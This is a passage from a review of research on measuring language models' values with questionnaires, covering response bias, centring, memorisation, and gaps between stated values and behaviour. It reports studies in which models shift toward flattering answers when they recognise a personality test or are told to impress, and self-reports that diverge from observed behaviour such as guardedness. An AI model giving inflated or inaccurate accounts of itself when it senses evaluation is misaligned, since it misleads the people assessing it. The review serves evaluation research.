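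Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight models, with an average absolute bias of 0.23 compared with 0.48. The average human profile had a bias of 0.09, but this is somewhat too low for a fair comparison because some people's tendency to agree cancels out other people's tendency to disagree. Compared with the median individual, proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Noise in the individual estimates makes people look more biased than they are, so the true gap is probably between these two comparisons. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant on any trait.

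The figure of 81–90% describes differences between models. It doesn't mean that 81–90% of any one model's answers come from bias. Here are three invented models on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Trait | Bias | Forward average | Reverse average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | −0.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 4.5 | +0.3 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

The correlation is +1, so bias explains all of the variation between the models. Yet each model rates the forward items three points above the reverse-keyed ones, so its answers follow the content. The real models look worse, because their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which suggests that many barely distinguished a statement from its opposite. But even if bias explained a similar share of the variation in a value questionnaire, that would not by itself show that each model's ranking was meaningless.

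### Do models tend to agree or disagree?

Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions. Other studies differ on which direction is more common, partly because the bias is easy to score incorrectly.

Braun asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, questions about legal texts. Each model first chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". It then answered versions such as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Acquiescence should have made the models endorse the first option more often. But in English, the plain yes/no version raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun concluded that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

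The results for the "disagree" version don't fit that conclusion well. A consistent model would answer "no" to it as often as it chose the first option in the original version. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in English, but answered "no" only 1,390 times. Braun counts this as an increase because the baseline is the 479 times the model chose the second option. All five models answered "no" less often than a consistent model would. A tendency to reject the statement, or a preference for the first option in the original version, would explain the English results better than a preference for the word "no". If the models preferred the first option, the yes/no versions were not the source of the bias.

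In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 text-generating models answer a Lithuanian workplace survey in the role of 100 real employees. Thirteen of the survey's 68 items are reverse-keyed. They also correct two scoring errors in their own earlier work that could easily occur in other studies.

In the data file, the human answers to reverse-keyed items had been reversed, but the model answers had not. For the item "I usually resist new ideas", the human average was 4.14 after reversal, while GPT-5.4 mini's unreversed average was 1.97. The human average before reversal was 1.86, so the apparent gap of more than two points was really 0.11.

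Second, their acquiescence index subtracted the reverse-keyed average from the forward average. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who answers 5 to everything scores 0, while someone who answers 5 to forward items and 1 to reverse-keyed items scores 4. The index therefore measures how well answers follow the content. The corrected index takes the mean of the forward and reverse-keyed averages and compares it with the midpoint of 3, so the first respondent is 2 points above the midpoint and the second is on it.

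GPT-5.4 mini's acquiescence exceeded people's by 1.29 human standard deviations before the corrections and by 0.21 after them. The model also dropped from first to tenth in the researchers' ranking of how well models reproduce the human data.

The median of the 47 models was only 0.21 standard deviations more acquiescent than people. But the typical model agreed less than people with forward items and more with reverse-keyed ones, so its two averages were 1.20 points apart, compared with 2.00 for people. This looks more like a preference for the middle of the scale than a general tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues left such a preference out of their response model, which allows only a constant shift.

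The evidence doesn't support one correction for all models, such as subtracting half a point from every answer. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one type of instrument but less stable across types, so a bias measured on a personality scale may not apply to a value questionnaire.

### The value questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items

Meyer and colleagues did not test any value questionnaires, and they say that whether their results extend beyond personality and risk has yet to be tested. Their analysis would be difficult to repeat on the SVS, PVQ or MFQ because none of the three has scored items where agreement lowers the score for a value.

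The PVQ-21 key from GESIS, a German social science institute, scores each value as the plain mean of its items. GESIS recommends inverting the answers, but only because that version's scale runs backwards, so all the items are still keyed in the same direction. The PVQ-40 key in Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire* also lists no reversed items. On the SVS, a higher importance rating always counts in favour of the value the item belongs to.

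The scored MFQ items are all forward-keyed too. The unscored question about being good at maths offers a small check, since a model that rates it as extremely relevant may be giving high ratings to everything, but one item isn't enough to measure the bias.

Schwartz's circle provides a partial substitute for reverse-keyed items. If models differed mainly in bias, their uncentred scores for opposing values, such as power and universalism, would tend to rise and fall together. But someone can want both wealth and a clean environment without contradiction, so rating both highly is weaker evidence of bias than agreeing with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

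Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items in a questionnaire, but nobody has tested whether this separates response bias from the trait being measured. Reversing the scale for every item didn't solve the problem in their study. Reversing it for half would be worth trying on the PVQ because it doesn't require new portraits, and new portraits might measure something different from the originals.

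### Which biases centring removes

Centring, which subtracts a respondent's average rating, is the usual defence against bias in Schwartz questionnaires. Suppose model X has no bias and model Y adds 0.9 to every rating:

| Value | X | Y without bias | Y as measured | X, centred | Y, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Self-direction | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
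| Security | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bias doesn't change the order of Y's values, but it distorts the uncentred comparison between the models. Y's score for power is higher than X's (2.6 compared with 2.0), when without the bias it would be lower (1.7). Centring removes the bias because it subtracts the mean, which contains the same 0.9 as each value's score. It also removes the real difference of 0.2 between the models' overall levels, which is why their centred benevolence scores are equal.

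Moral-foundation scores are more vulnerable to response bias because researchers usually don't centre them. In Aksoy's Russian results, for example, a constant bias of slightly less than one point would explain most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead over MistralNeMo on all six foundations.

A constant bias stops being harmless when ratings reach the top of the scale. In the next example, a model answers three items for each value on a scale from 1 to 6, and no rating can go above 6:

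| Value | No bias | Bias of +1 | Bias of +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 6, 3 (mean 5.00) | 6, 6, 4 (mean 5.33) | 6, 6, 6 (mean 6.00) |
| Security | 5, 5, 4 (mean 4.67) | 5 + 1, 5 + 1, 4 + 1 = 6, 6, 5 (mean 5.67) | 6, 6, 6 (mean 6.00) |
| Power | 2, 2, 1 (mean 1.67) | 3, 3, 2 (mean 2.67) | 5, 5, 4 (mean 4.67) |

With a bias of +1, security overtakes benevolence, because two of the benevolence ratings are already at the top of the scale. With a bias of +3, the two values tie. Centring can't restore the original order in either case.

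The five models that gave one answer to every personality item are the extreme case. If they did the same on the PVQ, every value would have a centred score of 0 and there would be no ranking, though sorting software would still list the values in some order, perhaps alphabetical. Ceiling effects also occur in more capable models. In the single-prompt runs by Hyland and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored at or near the maximum on both concern for others and tolerance, so the order of those two values is weak evidence of which has the higher priority for the model.

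Centring doesn't correct a preference for the middle of the scale either. If a model halves every rating's distance from the midpoint, centred scores of +1.0 and −1.6 become +0.5 and −0.8. The values keep their order, apart from ties caused by rounding to whole numbers, but the model's priorities look weaker than they are. Such a preference is plausible, since only about 3% of the typical model's answers in the Lithuanian survey were at the ends of the scale, compared with 27% of people's.

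### Socially desirable answers

Social desirability raises some ratings and lowers others, so it can change the order of values even when ratings are well below the top of the scale. Suppose a model would otherwise average 4.5 on achievement and 4.2 on benevolence. If desirability lowers achievement by 0.2 and raises benevolence by 0.6, benevolence moves ahead, 4.8 to 4.3, and centring the ratings doesn't restore the original order. Meyer and colleagues' method can't detect this change because their response model treats a desirable answer as part of the trait.

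In *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this bias by varying how many personality questions models saw. When the models could infer that they were taking a personality test, their scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* reports that a handful of questions was enough. If value questionnaires have a similar effect, putting all the items in one prompt could produce a more flattering ranking than presenting them separately.

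*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 personas with known personality profiles, and answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction moved scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

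The researchers then paired statements that two models had rated about equally desirable, and asked which statement in each pair was more accurate. With these pairs, the shift was statistically significant in only 4 of the 45 combinations. The paired format recovered the personas' true profiles somewhat less well, though it collected half as many answers.

This shows that models can inflate their ratings when told to, and that a different format makes this harder. It doesn't show how much they inflate ratings on an ordinary value questionnaire. A paired format would also prevent a model from giving every value the top rating, but power would be hard to match with benevolence because people approve of benevolence much more.

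Honesty about values is also harder to define for a model than for a person. When people exaggerate their kindness, their answers differ from how they behave. But developers train models to be helpful and inoffensive, so a model that rates benevolence highly because people approve of it may also act benevolently for much the same reason. The high rating would then be accurate, even though social approval explains it.

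### Memorised questionnaires

The questionnaires and many papers about them are online, so they are probably in models' training data. A model that recognised the PVQ could reproduce the typical human ranking without revealing any priorities of its own.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on the PVQ-40, the MFQ and two personality questionnaires. They gave the models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, and asked for the item's text. For the PVQ-40, the average similarity between the models' text and the real item was 0.37. This is lower than the 0.41 for a plain definition of the value the item measures, so the typical model didn't seem to know the wording. GPT-5 scored higher, at 0.54.

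When Han and colleagues hid the most informative word of each PVQ-40 item, the models supplied it 57% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 88% of the time. On the MFQ, the average was 35% and GPT-5 reached 81%. Some of these words can be guessed from the rest of the sentence, so the averages overstate memorisation. GPT-5's much higher figures probably reflect familiarity with the items, though a more capable model may also guess more accurately.

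The models were also good at matching items to values and at choosing the answer that would produce a requested score. On the PVQ-40, GPT-5's average error on the second task was 0.01 points, compared with 2.17 for random answers. Neither task requires memorisation, because the prompt included the item, the value and the answer options, and anyone who understood them could see that "very much like me" gives the highest score.

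Han and colleagues show that some models know the questionnaires well and can produce a chosen profile on request, but they do not establish whether models do this when asked to describe themselves. Familiarity could also make answers look less biased, since a model that recognises a scale may know how a coherent respondent would answer it. Meyer and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why bias was lower on personality scales (0.30) than on risk instruments (0.51), which models have probably seen less often.

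## Whether the questionnaire ranking appears in a model's other outputs

A model's questionnaire ranking may describe only how it answers questionnaires. Researchers can check this by measuring the same values in another way, for example from the model's replies to users, and comparing the two rankings. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of the same thing *convergent validity*.

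Low agreement between a questionnaire and a second measure of a model's values can mean that the two measure different things, or that one of them is noisy. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable the second measure is before they attribute the disagreement to the questionnaire.

### The probability of a reply

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Song, Choi and colleagues compared questionnaire rankings with rankings based on how likely models were to give certain replies. They tested eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each model completed the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21.

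The replies came from the Value Portrait dataset, which has 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, with five prepared replies to each. For the dataset, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and completed the PVQ-21. A reply was tagged with a value if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores on that value. An "achievement" reply is therefore one that achievement-minded people tend to see as similar to their own thinking, even if it never mentions success.

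Song and colleagues showed a model each query and calculated the log-probability of each prepared reply, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score for a value is

score = average over queries of (average log-probability of the replies tagged with that value).

The PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 rankings correlated at 0.74 on average, but the reply ranking correlated at only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the PVQ-21. Individual models varied a lot. The correlation between the reply ranking and the PVQ-40 was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

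The 0.74 is a generous standard of comparison, since the PVQ-21 is a short version of the same questionnaire with very similar portraits. A bigger problem is that adding up log-probabilities penalises long replies. A 20-token reply with an average log-probability of −2.0 per token scores −40, while a 30-token reply with an average of −1.5 scores −45, although its tokens are on average more predictable to the model. When Song and colleagues used averages per token instead, the correlations fell to −0.04 and −0.16, so the gap between the methods remains, but the figure of 0.31 depends on adding up the log-probabilities.

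The reply ranking may also contain very little information about values. On the PVQ-40, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with 23% for randomly shuffled labels. For reply probabilities, the real labels explained no more of the variation than shuffled ones in any of the eight models. A ranking computed from such scores would correlate weakly with almost any other ranking.

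A check with human data shows that the replies carry some information about values. Song and colleagues derived the tags from some of the participants and tested them on the others, who gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles. Their average ratings also differed by value more than chance would produce, whereas the models' probabilities did not. But the relationship was tiny for individual ratings (a partial correlation of 0.06), and people were rating replies rather than writing them. It is therefore reasonable to expect some agreement in models, but not a correlation near 0.74.

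The probability of a prepared reply is also arguably not behaviour, since a model might never write any of the five replies. These probabilities depend on length, tone and phrasing as well as values. To see how unusual the replies were, Song and colleagues ranked them by probability together with ten replies that the model wrote itself. The most probable prepared reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, but this ranged from 1 for both GPT-OSS models to 11 for both Gemma models. They describe their measure as between a questionnaire and free generation, which seems right. The study is good evidence that a questionnaire ranking doesn't predict these probabilities, but weaker evidence that it doesn't predict what a model would write.

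### Recognisable items

Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what each item measures. They asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait, and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 for perfect identification. Models averaged 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the Value Portrait replies.

They then rewrote all 40 items to make the values less obvious. For example, an item about wanting to be rich became one about a growing bank balance and a house, car and watch that most people could never afford. If recognition explains the consistency, answers to the new items should vary more within each value.

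Rewriting the values questionnaire had a small effect. The share of variation explained by the value fell from 53% to 43%, with a decline in five of the eight models (p = 0.078). The correlation with the reply ranking rose from 0.31 to 0.42. Rewriting had a clearer effect on a personality questionnaire, where the explained share fell from 49% to 24%.

This is a fairly weak test for values because the models still recognised most of the rewritten PVQ items, with an average F1 of 0.63 compared with 0.70 for the originals. The new items also cover narrower habits, which may have made answers less consistent. Someone can value security, for example, without double-checking the locks before bed. Recognisable wording probably explains some of the PVQ's consistency, but it is unclear how much.

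### What happens when the ranking changes

Researchers can also look for a connection by changing a model's questionnaire answers and checking whether its other outputs change with them. Song and colleagues did this with personas. They told seven models to answer as a man or a woman, someone younger or older, left-wing or right-wing, and with or without a university degree. They then used cosine similarity to compare the resulting changes in values with differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

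The average was 0.60 for the PVQ-40 and −0.03 for reply probabilities. The questionnaire also exaggerated the differences. Relative to the spread of each profile, its shifts were more than three times as large as those in people.

The average of −0.03 combines large positive and negative values. For reply probabilities, the similarity was −0.59 for the male persona and +0.62 for the female one, and −0.69 for the right-wing persona and +0.65 for the left-wing one. Men and women differ from the average person in roughly opposite directions, so similarities with opposite signs would result if both personas changed the probabilities in much the same way. Being given any persona may have mattered more than which one it was.

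Chat training also changed the two measures differently. In four models tested before and after this training, questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The corresponding scores for the models' replies rose in seven and fell in five.

A more direct approach is to train a model on the questionnaire answers. *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reported that this substantially changed behaviour. The revised version, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, more cautiously reports that the effect depends strongly on the model and the value.

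In the revised version, the researchers wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and collected ratings from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B. They trained a separate copy of each model for each value, changing the ratings of that value's statements to 1, the lowest, and leaving the other ratings as they were. They trained the control copy the same way, but on the unchanged ratings. On new statements about the chosen value, ratings fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points on the six-point scale, while ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

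Nie and colleagues tested the effect on moral judgements using Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with a value and the verdicts that people who care more or less about that value would give. In one post, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend money. Someone who cares less about security should be more likely to blame the poster.

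The measure of change adds the increase in probability of the expected verdict, subtracts the increase for the opposite one, and gives half credit for the third option. These are the average gains in percentage points for the seven values with enough posts:

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
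| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

Probability that moves from one verdict to its opposite counts twice in these figures, so Qwen's average gain of 18.5, for example, could come from a shift of about 9 points.

The conformity results show that changing the ratings does not guarantee a matching change in judgements. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording was the cause, since most conformity statements were about following rules or holding back. When they rewrote these statements to describe active behaviour, the gain became positive in all three models, at 2.0 to 3.6. Rewriting the statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism in the opposite way reduced their gains. Because the effect depends so much on phrasing, it is hard to describe it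 as simply weakening a value.

The models also played text-based adventure games. Lowering achievement reduced game scores in all three, while lowering power had mixed effects. The achievement result makes sense because players are instructed to complete achievements and collect points.

So survey answers and judgements are not completely separate inside these models. But the experiment does not show that the original ranking predicted the original judgements, because training changes the model and can alter both outputs together even if neither predicted the other well before.

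### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC*, published in August 2026, compares several kinds of output in the same situations. It gave 35 model configurations 5,144 situations from four datasets, including Value Portrait. The models rated prepared replies one at a time, chose between pairs of replies, and wrote their own answers. The ratings used the PVQ's six options, and every pair appeared in both orders.

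A program then labelled the texts with Schwartz's values so that each method produced a ranking for each model. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. These medians cover 17, 23 and 18 configurations respectively, because the rest gave too few usable outputs.

The 0.73 is partly a result of using the same prepared replies and labels in both rankings. Poor labels may have made the correlations with free answers too low. The program found no value in 47% of the free answers. Three people labelled 200 of the free answers, and the program's F1 score against their majority view of which values were present was only 0.33. An alternative program scored 0.81 on the 91 answers for which its output was available. The main program also had to judge whether a text supported or opposed a value, so identifying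 only which values were present isn't quite the task it was built for.

Before making a claim about a configuration, *STONIC* required at least 80% valid data and 80 usable situations in each of the four datasets. For a claim across datasets, the result also had to pass a corrected significance test, have the same direction in at least three datasets and hold when any one dataset was removed. No configuration had enough value labels to meet the coverage rule. The three correlations are therefore descriptive, and *STONIC* does not claim that any model has the same value profile across methods.

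In ten of the 17 configurations with usable data, models' ratings of the replies predicted which ones they chose. Those ten typically chose the reply they had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. This result does not depend on the value labels, so models can be fairly consistent about particular replies even when it is unclear which values the replies express. The models also strongly preferred their own free answers over the prepared replies, though they may have been favoring their own style.

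*STONIC* also reports a median correlation of 0.04 between the PVQ-40 ranking and the free-answer ranking. This figure covers only 14 configurations, whose correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.46. Each configuration answered each PVQ item once, and the portraits had no connection to the situations. *STONIC* treats the comparison as descriptive. The result is a reason not to assume that the two rankings agree, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated.

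Comparison is difficult partly because free text doesn't give a single ranking. Security ranked first in the free answers for two of *STONIC*'s datasets, benevolence in one and conformity in another. Nair and Wang (2026) found in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* that the length of the answer also matters. They tested small models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo families on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The models first chose between two actions, then wrote answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, putting the arguments for their preferred values first.

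To rank values from the choices, Nair and Wang used an algorithm designed to rate players in team games, treating the values behind the chosen action as the winning team. For the long answers, they scored each value by how early it appeared. The two rankings correlated only weakly, and chat training modestly strengthened the correlation. Answers with 10 arguments and answers with 20 agreed more with each other than either did with answers containing five.

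Neither method is a value questionnaire, and the long answers are partly self-reports because the models were instructed to put preferred values first. With 301 fine-grained values, many scores must rest on few examples. The study is still a useful warning that a questionnaire ranking could match a model's short answers but not its long ones.

### Questions written for models

Questionnaires written for humans might fail to predict models' behaviour because they ask about the wrong things. In June 2026, Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

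A factor analysis of the answers produced five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 on the same traits.

The correlation between models' self-reports and these ratings averaged 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for verbosity, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The correlation for guardedness was −0.14, although people's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five traits. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

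Noisy ratings can't explain most of the mismatch between self-reports and behaviour. People's ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with those of a panel of three language models. Four of the five self-report correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26 after correction for unreliability. So borrowed human concepts are not the only reason for the mismatch.

However, these are behavioural traits rather than values, and the correlations compare models with one another. The result counts against using questionnaires to compare models, but it is only indirect evidence about the order of values within a single model.

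### Does distance from the questionnaire explain the pattern?

One would expect agreement to fall as the task becomes less like a questionnaire. The table below compares the PVQ-40 ranking with other rankings. The figures from Song and colleagues are averages of correlations within each model. The *STONIC* figures are rougher because they are correlations between the average value rankings that the paper reports for different groups of models.

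| Compared with the PVQ-40 | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-21 | 0.74 | Song and colleagues |
| Rewritten PVQ-40 items | 0.72 | Song and colleagues |
| Choices between two replies | 0.42 | *STONIC* |
| Probabilities of prepared replies | 0.31 (−0.04 per token) | Song and colleagues |
| Free answers | 0.15 | *STONIC* |
| Ratings of single replies | 0.10 | *STONIC* |

Other versions of the questionnaire give rankings that agree well with the original's, and everything else agrees moderately at best. Format alone doesn't explain the differences, because rating single replies (the last row) uses the same scale as the PVQ yet has the lowest correlation. Conformity, for instance, ranks ninth on the questionnaire and first in the ratings.

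The content of the task seems to matter more than the response format. A portrait describes a person's general priorities, while a reply deals with a particular problem, such as a loan or divorce, and a model may rate it highly because it is good advice. Consistent with this explanation, making the PVQ items more concrete brought their ranking slightly closer to the reply ranking. Contreras measured the same tendencies with general statements and with short scenarios, both as self-reports, and found that the two rankings of models were unrelated. Shen, Singh and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between survey answers and action ratings. The content explanation is plausible but not established, because poor value labels could account for part of the pattern in *STONIC*.

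A high questionnaire rank for benevolence is a reasonable guide to a model's other outputs, but a high rank for universalism is not. Benevolence is in the top four under all four of *STONIC*'s methods, and it has the highest reply score in seven of Song and colleagues' eight models, though reply length may contribute to that. Universalism is second on *STONIC*'s questionnaire but sixth in ratings and choices and ninth in free answers. Power is last on the questionnaire, in choices and in free answers, but ranges from third to ninth in the reply probabilities.

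## The stated ranking as the baseline for value-action gaps

Researchers often call a mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices a value-action gap, by analogy with people who care about the climate but still fly on holiday. The size of the gap depends on both what the model chooses and how researchers record its stated values. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen and colleagues introduced ValueActionLens, a test that later studies have reused. Its baseline is quite different from a stated value ranking.

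### From 56 values to 7,392 statements

ValueActionLens uses 56 of Schwartz's values, such as social power, creativity and honesty. Shen and colleagues combined 12 countries with 11 topics, including politics, religion and health, to get 132 scenarios. In a typical prompt, they tell the model to suppose that it is from the United States and ask it to rate how strongly it agrees or disagrees with a value in the context of politics, from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree).

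Each question has eight versions because the question style (SVS or PVQ), the answer options, and the instructions for replying each come in two forms. Shen and colleagues average the eight answers, then reduce the average to "agree" or "disagree". For example, if a model answers 2 six times and 3 twice, the average is 2.25, which is on the "agree" side of the midpoint.

ValueActionLens covers 56 values in each of 132 scenarios, which produces 7,392 statements. These don't form a global ranking, and a model can agree with all 56 values in a scenario without putting any of them first. Its "alignment ranking" sorts values by the size of the value-action gap, not by importance.

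The baseline also has two weaknesses that a careful questionnaire study would avoid. Shen and colleagues don't centre the answers, so a model that tends to agree with everything will appear to hold nearly every value. The study also tells the model to be from a particular country, which is a persona prompt. If a model rejects social power in a Nigerian health scenario, its answer may reflect how it portrays a Nigerian person rather than the priorities of the default assistant.

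To test actions, Shen and colleagues show the model two actions for the same scenario and value, one that fits agreement with the value and one that fits disagreement. They again use eight prompts and vary the order of the actions. A language model wrote the actions, and people from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 and judged that 88% correctly reflected the intended position on the value. Wrongly labelled actions, like the other 12%, can create a mismatch even if the model is consistent.

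### Why 15% mismatches can give an F1 of 0.56

The main measure, the alignment rate, is an F1 score rather than the share of cases in which a model's action matched its stated answer. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average of the seven models, about 0.56, although its stated answer and its action differed in just 1,144 of 7,392 cases (15.48%).

Both figures can be right because F1 treats one answer as the positive one, and Shen and colleagues chose "disagree". The score is then

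F1 = 2 × (both disagree) / (2 × (both disagree) + mismatches).

The F1 score here treats "disagree" as the positive answer, so it leaves out cases where the model agrees with a value and also acts on it, which make up about three-quarters of GPT-4o-mini's answers. With 1,144 mismatches, an F1 of 0.564 implies about 740 cases where both answers were "disagree", which leaves about 5,508 where both were "agree". If "agree" were the positive answer, the same data would give an F1 of 0.91.

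The table repeats this calculation for two other models. The mismatch counts come from Shen and colleagues. The rows marked "est." are estimates because the published F1 scores are averages over countries or topics, which can differ from the F1 of all the answers pooled.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disagree (est.) | 740 | 383 | 155 |
| States agreement, acts against | 415 | 903 | 36 |
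| States disagreement, acts in favour | 729 | 203 | 1,385 |
| Both agree (est.) | 5,508 | 5,903 | 5,816 |
| Mismatches | 15.5% | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| F1, "disagree" positive | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| F1, "agree" positive (est.) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa (est.) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had slightly fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini but a much lower F1. It stated disagreement in only about 8% of cases, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o-mini, so there were fewer cases where its statement and action could both be "disagree". When "disagree" is rare, a modest number of mismatches is enough to lower F1.

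Shen and colleagues acknowledge that 70–80% of responses are "agree" and that F1 tends to be low in such data. They estimate that random answers would score an F1 of about 0.3. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimated counts imply a lower chance level of about 0.17, so its score of 0.56 is far above chance.

The mismatch rate can mislead in the other direction. If GPT-4o-mini had kept its stated answers but always chosen the action that fits agreement, it would have had about 20% mismatches, even though its actions would have ignored what it said. Cohen's kappa deals with this by asking how far agreement exceeds what the two sets of answers would produce by chance:

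kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 perfect agreement. The three models rank in the same order by kappa as by F1, so GPT-3.5-turbo's low score is not just an artifact of the coding. Its actions had little to do with its stated disagreements. But "aligned about half the time" would be a poor description of GPT-4o-mini.

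The same caution applies to comparisons with people. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) used the same coding to compare five models with 112 people. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1, at 0.529, but this doesn't mean that it agreed with people on only half of the values.

### Direction and strength

The second measure, alignment distance, is the absolute difference between the stated score and the action score after both are put on the same scale. It keeps information that the agree/disagree split discards, but it assumes that strong agreement with a value corresponds to an equally strong action.

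In a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the value-action gap*, Lakerveld (2026) tested recent open models from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.6 families on new dilemmas. Each dilemma had six actions, three that fitted the value and three that opposed it, in mild, moderate and strong versions. When the models had no persona, their most common stated answer was "strongly agree" (35.8%), while their most common action was one that mildly fitted the value (32.1%).

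If the six options are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, "strongly agree" is 1 and a mildly fitting action is 0.2. The distance is 0.8, larger than the average for any model in the thesis, even though the statement and the action both favor the value. By this measure, a person who strongly values honesty and chooses a tactful way of telling the truth would look inconsistent.

Alignment rate can worsen while alignment distance improves. When Gemma 4 31B played personas with moderate views, its average distance fell from 0.650 to 0.513, but its alignment rate also fell, by 0.054. Moderate answers are close together but also close to the line between agreeing and disagreeing, so small differences can turn agreement into disagreement.

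### How much noise lowers a correlation

Studies that compare two rankings usually report a correlation, which noise in either ranking pulls towards zero. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

The average agreement between two versions of the PVQ, 0.74, can serve as the reliability of the questionnaire ranking. If the ranking from actions had a reliability of 0.60, the expected correlation between the two would be √(0.74 × 0.60) = 0.67, even if the underlying rankings were identical. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.60. Imperfect reliability limited how well questionnaire scores could predict the Tolkien characters' donations in the same way.

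Averaging action rankings raises their highest expected correlation with the stated ranking. If a single action ranking has a reliability of 0.60, the average of four comparable ones has a reliability of 4 × 0.60 / (1 + 3 × 0.60) = 0.86, which raises the limit from 0.67 to 0.80. A study with few scenarios can therefore report a larger gap than one with many, even for the same model.

The formula works for rankings only under some conditions:

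- The reliabilities have to describe the order of values within one model. Cronbach's alpha doesn't, and neither does the stability of the order of models on one value.
- They have to describe the scores that the study actually compares. If it ranks averages over eight prompts, the reliability of a single prompt is too low.
- The errors in the two measures should be unrelated. If the same quirk of wording affects both, the observed correlation could be too high.
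- Psychologists derived the formula for scores, so it is only approximate for Spearman's ρ, especially with ten values and several near-ties.

It also treats all variation around one true ranking as random error. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a mixture of several rankings predicted models' choices better than a single ranking did, which casts doubt on that assumption. If a model ranks values one way at work and another way in family disputes, some of the variation treated as noise depends on context, and correcting for it would hide that. But according to the paper, its method can't fully separate several rankings from correlated noise, and nobody has independently validated the rankings it infers.

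Researchers in other fields face the same problem and call the limit a noise ceiling. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) compared models with brain recordings. No participant saw the same stimulus twice, so the ceiling came from agreement between participants. The equivalent here would be agreement between different models, but this would count real differences in their values as noise, so repeated measurements of the same model are better.

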